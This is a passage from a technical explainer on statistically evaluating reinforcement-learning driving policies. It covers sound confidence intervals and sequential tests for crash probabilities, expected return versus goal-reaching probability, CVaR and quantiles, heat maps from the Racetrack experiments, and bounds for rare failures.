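Even the better policy rarely starts this cleanly, and each crash delays the earliest run at which the test can accept 0.01 by about 69 runs, to run 360 with one crash and run 429 with two. Five crashes in the first 56 runs are enough to accept 0.02. By Wald's approximations, the test takes about 850 runs on average if p is 0.01 and about 680 if p is 0.02. A test with a fixed sample size needs about 1,550 runs for the same two error chances.

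The analyst can check the results after every run because the boundaries already allow for it. Any sequence of runs that ends at the upper boundary is at least 19 times as probable under 0.02 as under 0.01. Summed over all such sequences, the probability that a policy with p = 0.01 ends there is therefore at most 1/19, and the same argument applies to the lower boundary. This limit is about 0.053, slightly more than the 0.05 the analyst asked for, although Wald's boundaries keep the sum of the two error chances below 0.10. Boundaries of 20 and 1/20 would hold each chance to 0.05, and the shortest test ending at the lower boundary would then take 296 runs.

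The test is faster, but it doesn't reliably classify crash probabilities between the two values. If the true probability is 0.015, the test may give either answer, and it also tends to take longest in this region, about 1,200 runs on average. Budde and colleagues call the test sound if the user treats this indifference region as the counterpart of ε. A verdict for the lower risk is therefore good evidence against a crash probability of 0.02 or more, but weaker evidence that the probability is 0.01 or less. An ordinary confidence interval around the crash rate when the test stops is not valid, because the stopping time depends on the data.

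### What the recent work saves, and what the tools do

The two studies from 2024 measured savings in different settings. For estimating a single probability, Budde and colleagues reduce the number of runs from 18,445 to 9,701 by changing only the formula. The proceedings version of their TACAS 2025 paper has two inequality signs the wrong way round, so the extended version is better for checking the derivation.

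Meggendorfer and colleagues studied a harder problem, in which the program has to estimate every transition probability of the MDP from samples. Replacing Hoeffding's bound with Clopper–Pearson cut the number of samples by a factor of 1.20 to 1.44. This is less than the factor of 1.9 above because the program must divide κ among all the transitions, which leaves each a tiny share. For small ε, the ratio of Hoeffding's sample count to Clopper–Pearson's is close to 2·ln(2/κ)/z², where z is the number of standard deviations that the normal curve requires for that κ (1.96 for 0.05). The ratio is 1.92 for κ = 0.05, 1.40 for κ = 0.001 and 1.21 for κ = 0.000001.

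Their headline result is a much larger saving. With all improvements combined, nine benchmark problems needed between 2 and 134 times fewer samples, at the extreme 455 instead of 61,140. Most of the saving comes from using the structure of the model, for example by skipping transitions that cannot affect the answer or by merging a chain of steps into one. Simulating a fixed policy from start to finish already reduces each run to a single yes-or-no outcome, so an analyst who does that should not expect a saving this large.

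*What Are the Odds?* counts the Wilson interval with continuity correction, an adjusted version of the normal interval, among the sound methods. The later paper, which the same three researchers co-wrote, lists it as unsound because its coverage falls slightly below the stated confidence level when that level is high and p is close to 0 or 1. This is the range that matters for crash probabilities, so Clopper–Pearson is the safer choice.

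Statistical model checkers have been slow to adopt sound methods that need fewer runs. Budde and colleagues surveyed the default methods of existing tools. When the user fixes the number of runs, five of the eight tools that estimate probabilities used a sound method. When the user fixes ε, only two of ten did, and both relied on the Okamoto bound, which requires many runs. PRISM uses Student's t in both cases. Since version 3.1.281, the modes tool has used Clopper–Pearson with a precomputed number of runs by default.

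PyDSMC uses the standard methods unless the user sets a flag to use the sound ones. Gros and colleagues include the standard methods because other fields rely on them and they need few runs. In their experiments, Clopper–Pearson took about twice as many runs as normal intervals, a larger gap than the 97 runs at ε = 0.01. Most of the discrepancy probably arises because the tool fixes the Clopper–Pearson count for the worst case of p = 0.5, whereas the normal method stops as soon as its interval is narrow enough. No sound method exists for quantities without known bounds, such as some returns, so a default that covers every case has to be unsound for some of them.

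That excuse does not apply to a crash probability. Gros and colleagues recommend the sound methods for safety-critical uses, yet their sample program sets the flag for the return and omits it for the probability of hitting an obstacle. In their results for that task, the normal interval for the collision probability after 1,000 runs is 0.0 to 0.0, which would mean the policy never collides, and no finite sample can support that conclusion.

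## Goal-reaching probability and expected return as measures of quality

The run counts given so far are for estimating probabilities. Deep reinforcement learning instead maximises the expected return, and researchers usually evaluate a finished policy by its return. Ranking policies by return can give a different order from ranking them by goal-reaching probability, and the expected return is also harder to bound from samples than a probability.

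### Why training uses the return

In principle a designer could train on the goal-reaching probability itself. If the reward is 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, and the discount factor is 1, each run returns 1 if the car reaches the goal and 0 otherwise, so the expected return equals the goal-reaching probability. But an untrained network learns almost nothing from such a reward, because it drives more or less at random and nearly all its runs return 0, whether the car crashes on the first step or just short of the goal line. *DSMC Evaluation Stages* (Gros, Groß et al., 2023) calls this reward structure extremely sparse and unsuited to training in large state spaces. Even with a reward that punishes crashes, a network can train for a long time before its first success. When Gros and colleagues trained a network that always began on the start line of their Ring track, it first reached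 the goal after about 17,000 training runs, and its average return jumped only then.

Designers therefore train on a substitute such as the Racetrack rewards, taken here as 100 for reaching the goal and −50 for a crash, with a discount factor of 0.99. *DSMC Evaluation Stages* adds a penalty of 5 for each step the car stands still. Its reward values were chosen through experiments to make deep Q-learning perform best.

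The crash penalty is difficult to set. Suppose that the best attempt from some cell reaches the goal at step 10 with probability q and otherwise crashes at step 5. Its expected return is 91.4q − 48.0(1 − q), while a parked car gets 0 if standing still carries no penalty. The attempt has the higher expected return only if q is above 0.34. With a crash penalty of 200, the threshold rises to 0.68, so a policy that maximises the return leaves the car parked even where it could reach the goal six times out of ten. Gros and colleagues found that heavier penalties produced policies that stood still or drove in circles, while lighter ones produced policies that crashed quickly.

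Reward shaping, which adds small rewards for partial progress, can in principle make learning easier without changing which policy is best. *DSMC Evaluation Stages* notes that this is not always possible and can take substantial manual work for each task. Other researchers derive the reward automatically from a temporal logic formula, but when the task is to reach the goal without a crash, this again produces a positive reward at the goal, a negative one for a crash and zero elsewhere.

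### Policies that the return puts in the wrong order

Five invented policies show where the measures disagree. The rewards and the discount factor are the same as above, and standing still costs nothing.

| Policy | Expected return | Goal-reaching probability | Crash probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast: arrives at step 10 in 90% of runs, crashes at step 5 in 10% | 77.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Careful: arrives at step 40 in every run | 67.6 | 1 | 0 |
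| Timid: arrives at step 10 in 50% of runs, stays parked in 50% | 45.7 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bold: arrives at step 10 in 60% of runs, crashes at step 5 in 40% | 35.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Parked: never moves | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fast driver's expected return is 0.9 · 100 · 0.99⁹ − 0.1 · 50 · 0.99⁴ = 82.2 − 4.8 = 77.4. The careful driver, which never crashes and always arrives at step 40, gets 67.6. Arriving 30 steps later lowers the careful driver's return by about 24 points, whereas crashing in every tenth run lowers the fast driver's by only about 14. The fast driver would have to crash in about 17% of its runs for its return to fall to the careful driver's.

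A crash penalty of 153 would reverse this order, giving the careful driver a slightly higher expected return, but it would also make parking the better choice wherever the best attempt succeeds less than about 62% of the time. Removing discounting would also reverse the order, with expected returns of 100 for the careful driver and 85 for the other, but Gros and colleagues found that discounting improved learning.

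The two measures disagree in the other direction for the timid and bold drivers. The timid driver has the higher return, but the bold driver reaches the goal more often. Which is better depends on how bad a crash is compared with a failure to arrive. For a delivery robot that someone can collect and restart, the timid policy is probably preferable, and goal-reaching probability alone would not show that.

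Crash probability alone does not distinguish the parked car from the careful one, so Gros and colleagues call goal-reaching probability the stronger property. Together, the two probabilities distinguish all five drivers in the table.

### What separate evaluation runs revealed

An engineer using deep Q-learning normally decides how long to train from the learning curve, which plots return against the number of training runs. On the Barto-big track, the curve peaked after 90,000 training runs, slightly above its value after 70,000, so the engineer would keep the later network. Gros and colleagues estimated the goal-reaching probability of both networks from every cell. The later network was better overall, but in an area near the start this probability fell below 0.25 in places.

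Training runs in this experiment began anywhere on the map, so the cells near the start carry little weight in the average, although a real race begins there. The average goal-reaching probability over all cells rose, so it would have hidden the drop too. The example is therefore as much evidence against averaging over starting positions as against using the return. It compares only one pair of networks on one track, so it does not show how often further training causes such a drop.

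A training curve is also a poor measure of the return itself. It averages the returns of recent training runs (500 in one plot from the Racetrack study) while the network is still changing and the car is still exploring. In the deep Q-learning set-up of *DSMC Evaluation Stages*, the car has a 5% chance of taking a random action at each step when training ends. At that rate, about 64% of 20-step runs contain at least one random action, whereas a finished policy would take none.

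In the study that introduced PyDSMC, Gros and colleagues measured how far training curves differ from a policy's performance without exploration. After every learning step, they ran the policy with exploration switched off and used these runs only for measurement. They tested policies trained by PPO on Racetrack and on a version of Minigrid, a family of small navigation tasks, and policies trained by another algorithm on Half Cheetah, a simulated running robot. The training curve lay mostly outside the confidence interval of the separate evaluation. The gap remained when they averaged over ten training runs with different random seeds, and when they showed the lowest and highest values among the ten.

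The curves also peaked at different times. The network saved at the peak of the training curve would have had a substantially lower return than the best network from the same run. Gros and colleagues found cases where the training curve was a good guide, but they describe these as rare and say they had to look for them. They do not count how often each outcome occurred across a broad set of tasks, and they acknowledge that evaluating after every learning step may take too much computation in practice.

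When an engineer picks the saved network with the highest estimate, that estimate also tends to be too high, even if it comes from separate evaluation runs. Suppose 100 saved networks all reach the goal with probability 0.8, and the engineer estimates each probability from 500 runs. The highest of the 100 estimates will be about 0.845 on average, by chance alone. The engineer needs fresh runs of the chosen network to get an unbiased estimate.

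### Reading several measures together

The same study evaluated finished policies on eight benchmark tasks and reported several properties for each. In the Minigrid task, an agent must reach a goal cell while three obstacles move at random. It receives 1 − 0.9 · steps/144 for reaching the goal, −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The policy had a mean discounted return of 0.14. An agent that reaches the goal almost immediately in 57% of runs and collides in the other 43% could have the same return.

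The other measurements point to a different fault. The agent reached the goal in 49% of runs, an average run took 112 steps, and the sample contained no collisions. Gros and colleagues conclude that the agent frequently stands still until the step limit. The mean undiscounted return was 0.25, so a successful run earned about 0.51 on average, which corresponds to about 78 steps. For the overall average to be 112, the unsuccessful runs must have lasted about 145 steps, close to the 144 in the reward formula, so they did run out of time. The averages don't show whether the agent stood still or wandered in circles, but a custom PyDSMC property that counts moves could.

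In MountainCar, a car has to climb out of a valley. The policy succeeded in practically every run, but its mean discounted return was only 41.4 out of a possible 100. This is mainly because an average run took 81 steps, and discounting reduces a goal reward of 100 to about 45 over that many steps. Without discounting, the return was 95.1, and the penalty for acceleration accounts for the remaining gap of about 5 points.

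A third task, ProcGrid Traffic Gym, resembles Racetrack with randomly generated tracks. The policy reached the goal in 84% of runs, crashed in 8%, and did neither in the remaining 8%. The crash probability therefore covers only half of the failures.

### Why a mean return is harder to bound

Each run contributes 0 or 1 to an estimated probability, so a rare run missing from the sample has little effect. A missing run can matter much more for expected return, because its return can be far larger than any in the sample. Suppose each run returns 1,000 with probability 0.001 and 0 otherwise, so that the mean is 1. A sample of 500 runs then has about a 61% chance of containing only zeros, in which case the normal confidence interval shrinks to the single point 0. In an example of this type, Budde and colleagues measured a coverage of about 39% for a nominal 95% interval.

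If every return is known to lie between a and b, the Okamoto–Hoeffding bound requires (b − a)² times as many runs as it does for a probability with the same error and κ. With a reward of 100 for the goal and −50 for a crash, the range is 150, and an error of at most 1 point with κ = 0.05 takes 41,500 runs. The penalty of 5 for standing still widens the range. In a run of 100 steps, a car that stood still for 99 steps and then drove into an adjacent wall would return about −334. This increases the range to about 434 and the number of runs to about 347,000, even if the policy never behaves like that.

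**Empirical Bernstein stopping (EBStop)** uses the spread of the observed returns to save runs. In its usual form, the bound on the error is

σ̂ · √(2 ln(3/κ)/n) + 3(b − a) · ln(3/κ)/n

where σ̂ is the standard deviation of the sample. The range appears only in the term that is divided by n, which soon becomes small, so policies with consistent returns need fewer runs. EBStop checks after every run whether the error is small enough and stays sound by giving each check only a small share of κ. For the Minigrid return of 0.14, PyDSMC demanded a relative error of 2.5%, or about 0.0035. EBStop needed 249,000 runs. Hoeffding's inequality would have required about 600,000 for the same error, and the normal approximation only about 14,000, without the guarantee.

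**The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality (DKW)** starts from the share of runs whose return is at most x, written F̂(x). The true probability of a return of at most x is F(x). With probability at least 1 − κ, the two differ by no more than

Δ = √(ln(2/κ) / (2n))

for all values of x at the same time. This gives a band around the whole distribution. To get the largest mean that fits inside the band, the analyst takes the lowest share Δ of the returns and moves them up to b. For the smallest mean, the analyst moves the highest share Δ down to a.

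In 10,000 runs of Breakout, an Atari game in which a ball knocks out blocks, Gros and colleagues got a mean discounted return of 1.55, with an interval of [1.52; 13.28]. With κ = 0.05, Δ is 0.0136. The return cannot be below 0, and they set its upper bound at 864, the highest possible score. The upper end of the interval comes from moving 1.36% of the runs up to 864, which adds about 11.7 to the mean. The lower end comes from moving the best 1.36% down to 0, which subtracts only 0.03. Because the upper end depends almost entirely on the number 864, it doesn't measure the agent's skill.

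Adding runs lowers the upper end very slowly. Bringing it within 0.05 of the mean would take about 550 million runs, and the 10,000 runs already took more than ten hours. Knowledge of the game would help more. If an analyst could show that the ball never breaks more than one block in ten steps, the discounted return could not exceed about 73, and the same 10,000 runs would give an upper end of about 2.5.

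The DKW interval always lies inside the Hoeffding interval and is at best half as wide. Budde and colleagues compared the two on 44 benchmark problems with 500,000 runs each and found that Hoeffding intervals were on average 1.72 times as wide as DKW intervals. Because DKW needs a fixed number of runs, they recommend it when the analyst sets n and Hoeffding's inequality when the analyst sets ε.

All these guarantees depend on correct bounds on the return. For ProcGrid Traffic Gym, Gros and colleagues state that the undiscounted return lies between −100 and 150, but they report a mean of 208.8. The subgoal rewards add up to 100 and reaching the goal adds 150, so the maximum should be 250. If the evaluation used the stated bounds, the sound method gives no guarantee for that row.

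Some returns have no upper bound. If each attempt to start a car's engine adds 1 to the return and succeeds with probability 1/2, the expected return is 2, but the return can be arbitrarily large. No statistical method can guarantee its coverage for every distribution of this kind. Budde and colleagues prove that for a finite Markov chain, limits on the number of states, the rewards and the smallest transition probability can substitute for the missing bound. The result is not yet practical, because even for a chain with five states their construction has to follow runs for more than 100 million episodes of five steps each. If the rewards are never negative, DKW still gives a sound lower bound on the mean, because unseen runs can only raise it.

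If no reward exceeds r, the discounted return cannot exceed r/(1 − γ), which is 100r for γ = 0.99. A step limit also bounds the return if the rewards are bounded. However, Gros and colleagues assumed no bounds on the return for the four simulated robots in the PyDSMC benchmarks, so the tool used Student's t intervals.

### Quantiles and conditional value at risk

A mean can also hide a small share of very poor runs, even when it is estimated precisely. The Half Cheetah policy had a mean undiscounted return of about 3,247, with a standard deviation of 1,146. If the returns were normally distributed, about 0.2% of runs would have a negative return, but the estimated share was 0.9%.

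The t-quantile, also called the value at risk, describes this lower tail. It is the smallest value v for which a run has a return of at most v with probability at least t:

Q_t = inf { v : P(X ≤ v) ≥ t }

The conditional value at risk, CVaR_t, is the average return over the worst share t of runs. With v = Q_t and P = P(X < v), it is

CVaR_t = (1/t) · (P · E[X | X < v] + (t − P) · v)

The second term is there because the worst share t may include only some of the runs that return exactly v. For the fast driver and t = 0.2, the worst fifth of the runs consists of all the crashes (10%) and an equal share of arrivals. The 0.2-quantile is 91.4, and

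CVaR₀.₂ = (0.1 · (−48.0) + 0.1 · 91.4) / 0.2 = 21.7

The careful driver always returns 67.6, so its CVaR is also 67.6. This is much higher than the fast driver's CVaR, and the careful driver's stays higher for every t below about 0.59. The fast driver has the higher 0.2-quantile, but that quantile does not depend on how bad the runs below it are.

Until recently, statistical model checkers estimated only means, including probabilities. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means*, obtain intervals for both tail measures from a single DKW band and have added them to the modes tool. With 10,000 runs and κ = 0.05, the interval for the 0.3-quantile extends from the 2,865th to the 3,136th smallest return, the positions that correspond to 0.3 − Δ and 0.3 + Δ. The returns need not be bounded, but a useful lower limit requires Δ to be smaller than the quantile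 level t, which for the 1% quantile takes at least 18,445 runs.

Quantile intervals can also fail to narrow as the analyst adds runs. The fast driver crashes with probability exactly 0.1, so its 0.1-quantile is −48.0, but with a crash probability of 0.0999 it would be 91.4. No sample can separate these two probabilities with certainty, so the interval continues to span −48.0 to 91.4. This can happen whenever the crash probability is close to the quantile level t, because crashes and arrivals in Racetrack produce separate groups of returns.

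CVaR changes gradually, so it does not have this defect, but its interval requires a lower bound on the return, which is −50 in the example. Suppose 10,000 runs of each driver match the true proportions exactly. The interval for CVaR₀.₁ is then [−48.3; −29.1] for the fast driver and [51.6; 67.6] for the careful one, so the sample is easily large enough to distinguish them. The lower end for the careful driver is well below 67.6 because DKW allows for up to 1.36% of runs crashing immediately.

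The method does not need an upper bound on the return, so it can bound CVaR from both sides even when the mean can only be bounded from below. On a coupon-collecting model with 17 billion states, Budde and colleagues could give only a lower limit of 11.8 for the mean after 1,000 runs, while the interval for CVaR₀.₃ was [7.28; 9.21]. When high values are bad, as with the number of steps or the fuel used, the average over the worst runs does need an upper bound, but a quantile still does not.

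### The case for the return

Despite these problems, the return contains information that the two probabilities leave out. A driver that always arrives after 10 steps and one that always arrives after 9,000 both have a goal-reaching probability of 1. In MountainCar, the undiscounted return showed that the policy climbed the hill with little acceleration, whereas the goal-reaching probability would have been the same with the engine at full power. The return can also be a reasonable guide to success, as in the Racetrack maps of *DSMC Evaluation Stages*, where it correlates with goal-reaching probability.

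An analyst can often measure speed and cost separately. Gros and colleagues suggest measuring either the probability of reaching the goal within a given number of steps or the expected number of steps to reach it. Both are easier to explain than a discounted sum, and the probability is easier to bound. The expected number of steps may need an upper bound, such as the step limit.

The strongest reason to keep the return is that a network can learn from it. The return can therefore remain the training signal while estimates of goal-reaching probability determine where the network needs more practice. *DSMC Evaluation Stages* tests this arrangement.

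## What the Racetrack experiments found

Gros and colleagues presented the first Racetrack experiments in June 2020. Their 2022 journal article repeats them and adds a study of how DSMC scales with track size. The experiments are case studies of a few small networks. They show which faults DSMC can reveal in a policy, but they are weak evidence of how well policies trained with deep reinforcement learning drive in general.

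The three tracks, Barto-small, Barto-big and Ring, come from a 1995 article by Barto, Bradtke and Singh on planning. Gros and colleagues used deep Q-learning to train a separate network for each track. They tried several designs and settled on two hidden layers of 64 neurons, because they wanted the simplest network that still learned to drive usefully. Unless stated otherwise, the training runs began at random points of the track with the car at rest, and the steering failed with probability 20%.

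After training, they placed the car at rest in one cell and simulated the frozen network until modes could give an estimate for ε = 0.01 and κ = 0.05. They repeated this for every cell on the track and made a heat map by colouring each cell according to its estimate.

The colour scale is coarse for bad policies and fine for good ones. Baier and colleagues use the limits 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9, 0.97, 0.99 and 0.998 in one legend for the goal-reaching probability. The error bound is too loose to separate the top bands reliably. A cell with a true probability of 0.985 may get any estimate from 0.975 to 0.995 within the bound, so it may appear in the wrong band.

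### Crash probabilities on the three tracks

For each track, Gros and colleagues mapped the crash probability of the network with the highest return, the usual measure of performance. The probability was below 0.1 in most cells on Barto-small, but above 0.5 over significant parts of Barto-big and Ring.

The crash probability generally increased with distance from the goal line. Some increase is expected, because a car has more chances to crash on a longer drive. A car that crashes with probability 2% at every step has an 18% chance of crashing within 10 steps and a 51% chance within 35. But distance does not explain everything, since on Barto-small the crash probability was relatively high in the left turn just before the goal.

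A dark cell marks a start position from which cars often crash, though the crash may happen elsewhere on the track. If half of all cars crash at one bend, every start cell from which cars drive through it has a crash probability of at least 0.5, while the cells after the bend may look safe. To find the bend, the analyst has to follow the track to where the colour changes.

A crash map also does not show how much of the risk a better driver could avoid, since a parked car has a crash probability of 0 in every cell. Comparing a policy with a better driver requires the probability of reaching the goal.

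### The stress test at 50% noise

On Barto-big, Gros and colleagues took the network trained with 20% noise and estimated its goal-reaching probability from every cell, first at 20% noise and then at 50%. They also removed the network from the model and used mcsta, the exhaustive model checker of the Modest Toolset, to compute the highest goal-reaching probability any policy can achieve at 50% noise.

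At 50% noise, the network matched the optimal values only near the goal line and fell well short of them elsewhere. Even the optimal policy was not certain to reach the goal, so part of the risk came from the road. Without the map of optimal values, an analyst could not tell how much of the loss came from the road and how much from the network.

In the four-state corner from the first section, the driver that goes east and then turns north would reach the goal with probability 0.5 at this noise level instead of 0.8. The driver that cuts the corner diagonally would still always reach it, so the drop is due entirely to the first driver's choice of route.

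Braking distances suggest why a network trained at 20% noise would do badly at 50%. A car with velocity (4, 0) travels 6 cells while braking if the steering always works. Every failed attempt adds a step at the current speed, and if attempts fail with probability f, the expected number of failures at each speed is f/(1 − f). The expected braking distance is therefore

6 + (4 + 3 + 2 + 1) · f/(1 − f)

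which gives 8.5 cells at 20% noise and 16 cells at 50%. A driver that brakes 10 cells before a wall has a reasonable margin on the first road and usually crashes on the second.

The optimal policy was computed for 50% noise, but the network had never trained at that level. The gap between them may therefore arise because the network learned imperfectly, because it learned well for a different noise level, or both. Running the optimal policy for 20% noise on the track with 50% noise would help to separate these causes.

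The optimal map for 50% noise also gives, for each cell, a lower bound on the best goal-reaching probability at 20% noise. A driver at 20% noise can reproduce the 50% conditions by choosing its intended acceleration with probability 0.625 and (0, 0) otherwise. The acceleration then takes effect with probability 0.625 · 0.8 = 0.5, and the rest of the time the velocity stays the same, exactly as at 50% noise. So if the network at 20% noise does worse from some cell than the optimal policy at 50%, the noise cannot be the reason.

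The hand-written controller had a moderately lower probability of reaching the goal than the best networks. Gros and colleagues leave the analyst to decide whether the stress test's 50% noise is too severe a requirement or whether to reject the network and ask for more training.

### Training from the start line on Ring

In the Ring experiment, Gros and colleagues trained one network on runs that always began on the start line and another on runs that began anywhere on the track. They then mapped each network's probability of reaching the goal.

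The network trained from the start line learned nothing useful about the upper part of the track. Its first successful run came late and happened to take the lower route. Training was then strongly biased towards that route and stopped exploring others. This is a plausible result of how deep Q-learning explores. The car mostly takes the acceleration with the highest predicted return, and an occasional random acceleration is unlikely to carry it all the way along a different route.

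Random starts require the network to learn more, since it has to handle every part of the track, but they still produced much more effective and robust learning. Some runs begin close to the goal, so the network receives its first rewards early and can then learn to drive from cells farther away.

The learning curves could not have revealed the missing route, because a network that reaches the goal by the lower route collects good returns from the start line whatever it would do elsewhere. Comparing the two curves at the end of training would not have helped either, because runs with random starts are shorter on average. Discounting therefore reduces their returns less, and their curve ends higher for reasons unrelated to driving quality.

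The fault would only have lowered the average over all start cells, and a policy that sometimes fails from every cell could have the same average. An engineer can use the map to find the cells that need more training runs, such as those near the start of Barto-big, where it showed a drop after 90,000 training runs.

If the car always begins on the start line and the lower route is always open, the policy may never need the missing upper route. However, Gros and colleagues consider the fault serious for a policy that has to be robust across most of its environment. They chose to show Ring because the effect was most striking there, and the comparison involves only one pair of networks, so it does not show how often training from a fixed start results in a missing route.

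### What one start state per cell leaves out

Every estimate on these maps is for a car at rest. If each component of the velocity can range from −5 to 5, each cell corresponds to 121 states, and the map covers only one of them.

The difference can be large. In the corner example, a car at rest in the corner can accelerate north and try again if the steering fails. Its goal-reaching probability can therefore be 1, and a map for cars at rest would give the cell the best colour. A car in the same cell with velocity (1, 0) is moving towards the wall and has one chance to stop or turn, so its goal-reaching probability is at most 0.8.

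The estimates include some moving states, because a car that starts at rest soon moves and the runs include whatever speeds the policy reaches. The map is therefore suitable for a car that always starts from a standstill. It does not cover a car that is already moving at high speed when the policy takes over, or one that a disturbance pushes into a state the policy would never have reached by itself.

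Gros and colleagues describe the heat map as a special case of a more general method, in which the analyst divides the states into groups, tests one representative of each group and displays the results. Gros and colleagues leave open how to choose the groups, but suggest that grouping by physical location may work in many applications. A policy that schedules jobs on a computer has no obvious equivalent of a track, and a poorly chosen group could contain dangerous states even though its representative is safe.

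### Hundreds of estimates at once

Each estimate on a map has up to a 5% chance of being off by more than 0.01. Barto-big has 990 cells, but many of them are wall. Baier and colleagues print a track of this size cell by cell, and about 550 of its cells are road. A map with 550 estimates could contain about 28 that are off by more than 0.01. If each estimate had the full 5% chance of error, independently of the others, the chance that all 550 were right would be 0.95⁵⁵⁰, less than one in a trillion.

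The analyst can restore the 95% for the whole map by dividing κ among the cells, as with repeated looks at a single policy. Each of m estimates gets an error chance of κ/m, and the total stays at or below κ even if the estimates depend on one another. The Okamoto–Hoeffding formula then becomes

n ≥ ln(2m/κ) / (2ε²)

The table gives the results for ε = 0.01 and κ = 0.05. Its last row covers all 121 velocities in each of the 550 road cells.

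| Estimates on the map | Expected errors at 5% each | Runs per estimate with κ divided | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 18,445 | 18,445 |
| 550 | 27.5 | 49,994 | 27.5 million |
| 990 | 49.5 | 52,933 | 52.4 million |
| 66,550 | 3,328 | 73,973 | 4.9 billion |

The number of runs per estimate grows logarithmically with the number of cells, m, so doubling m adds only about 3,500 runs to each estimate. Most of the extra computation for a larger map comes from the greater number of estimates. The Clopper–Pearson method with a fixed number of runs would reduce the 52,933 runs per estimate to about 41,000.

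For the published maps, the number of runs that modes performed varied from cell to cell instead of being fixed at 18,445, and Gros and colleagues mapped these run counts too. The hand-written controller needed more runs than the networks because it drove more riskily and its results varied more. Adjusting the number of runs saves work but reduces the safety margin. With 18,445 runs in each of 550 cells, only about 4 estimates would be off by more than 0.01 even if every true probability were 0.5. With adjusted run counts, the number could be much closer to 28, or higher if the stopping rule is unsound.

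Most of the wrong estimates would be nearly right. If each cell gets the 9,604 runs of the normal approximation and has a true probability of 0.5, the chance of an error above 0.02 is about 1 in 11,000 per cell, so only about one map in twenty would contain such an error. The finding that crash probabilities exceeded 0.5 over large parts of two tracks is therefore safe without dividing κ among the cells.

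Other claims need the division because they rely on every estimate at once, such as the claim that no start cell has a crash probability above 0.05. Naming the most dangerous cell on the map also needs it, because the highest of 550 estimates is likely to be too high by chance.

### From heat maps to individual runs and traffic

The Racetrack group soon built a visual tool, *TraceVis*, that removes some limits of the heat maps. It uses data from runs for every combination of start position and velocity, and the user can select which velocities to display. The tool draws the track in three dimensions and places a box on each start cell, with colour and height showing the crash probability from that cell. The height of each box on the walls shows how likely the car is to crash at that point. A user who sees a dark region can therefore look up where cars that start there end up, which the heat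 map does not show.

The user can then open the individual runs from one start configuration, grouped by where they ended. Baier and colleagues hope this will help distinguish crashes caused mainly by a bad policy decision from those caused by noise. The heat map cannot show this difference because each cell reduces thousands of runs to one number.

Baier and colleagues also report a map based on proof instead of sampling. For each cell, they used a program analysis to try to prove that the car eventually reaches the goal. Cells are green where the proof succeeded and red where the analysis could not prove any property. A red cell differs from a dark cell on a DSMC map because the policy might still drive perfectly from there. They used the map to compare a moderately trained network with a well-trained one.

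Later work on more realistic driving has made the maps harder to draw. *Visual Analysis of Action Policy Behavior* (Gros, Groß and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy for ProcGrid Traffic Gym, the Racetrack-like environment from the PyDSMC study. The environment adds other cars, ice that can make the car slide, sand that can stop it, and broken road that can damage its tyres. A navigation system chooses the route, and the network only has to drive along it without an accident. Because the network's input is a window of fixed size, it can train on small maps and then drive on larger ones.

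With traffic, the agent's cell describes its situation much less completely. Three other cars on 550 road cells can be arranged in up to 166 million ways for each position of the agent. Gros and colleagues write that it is "very unclear" how to extend the earlier displays of model checking results to this setting.

Their alternative starts from recorded runs and marks the critical states. A state is critical if a crash will follow within D steps unless at least one car changes its velocity, and a crash itself has D = 0. At each position on the track, the tool draws four rings for D = 0, 1, 2 and 3, each coloured by the number of recorded states with that value of D. Because the colours show counts, not probabilities, a frequently visited position can look worse than a rarely visited one that is more dangerous per visit.

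In a test of the display with 68 students, half used a simpler version that showed the runs without the rings, velocities or highlighted critical states. In the first part, the students classified given situations, for example as an avoidable accident or one caused by noise. Those with the full tool did better on most questions, but none of the differences was statistically significant. In the second part, the students had 30 minutes to find and explain an example of each of seven kinds of situation. Those with the full tool gave about 15% more correct answers and explained 90% of their correct answers accurately, an improvement of 22% over the control group. The differences in this part were significant at the 99% level.

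The study measured how well people understand particular situations, but participants were not asked to judge how often the policy fails. Gros and colleagues propose adding statistical model checking results to the display in future work. This would first require a way to filter the traffic situations in each region of the map.

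## What sampling misses when failures are rare

A map or display built from recorded runs can show only the crashes that happened in those runs. If a policy crashes with probability 1 in 10,000 and the analyst simulates 1,000 runs, the chance that none of them crashes is

(1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905

If a policy fails in 1 of every 10,000 runs on average, a sample of 1,000 runs has about a 90% chance of containing no failures. That chance is still 37% with 10,000 runs and falls to 5% only at about 30,000. Gros and colleagues concede in their 2022 article that the number of samples "may explode" for rare events.

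### What a clean record proves

A clean record still limits how high the failure probability p can plausibly be. The analyst looks for the value of p at which n runs without a failure would occur in only 5% of batches:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If 1,000 sampled runs contain no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the policy's failure probability is 0.00299. A policy that fails more often than that would complete 1,000 runs without a failure less than 5% of the time.

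The natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996, so the bound equals 1 − exp(−2.996/n), which is always below 3/n and close to it when n is large. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this well-known "rule of three" to surgeons who read about operations with no recorded complications. They give it for more than 30 patients. With fewer, it overestimates the bound by more. After 5 trials without a failure, it gives 0.6, while the exact bound is 0.45.

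The Okamoto–Hoeffding bound is loose when no run fails. Its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, whereas the zero-failure bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Showing at 95% confidence that p is below 0.001 takes about 1.5 million runs without a failure under Okamoto–Hoeffding, but only 2,995 with the exact calculation.

The table gives the exact counts for three claims. Its last column assumes about 2.5 seconds per run. That was the speed of an experiment in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018), where 110,000 runs of a simulated humanoid that has to stand without falling took about 77 hours.

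| Claim about the failure probability | Clean runs for 95% confidence | Clean runs for 99% confidence | Time for 95% at 2.5 seconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10⁻³ | 2,995 | 4,603 | 2 hours |
| Below 10⁻⁶ | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 | 87 days |
| Below 10⁻⁹ | 3.0 billion | 4.6 billion | about 240 years |

These counts assume that no run fails. If the analyst allows one failure, the claim "below 10⁻³" requires about 4,740 runs instead of 2,995, and the analyst has to choose between the two tests before sampling. An analyst who plans 2,995 runs, sees one failure and continues to 4,740 has two chances to pass. A policy with a failure probability of exactly 10⁻³ would pass this combined test 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

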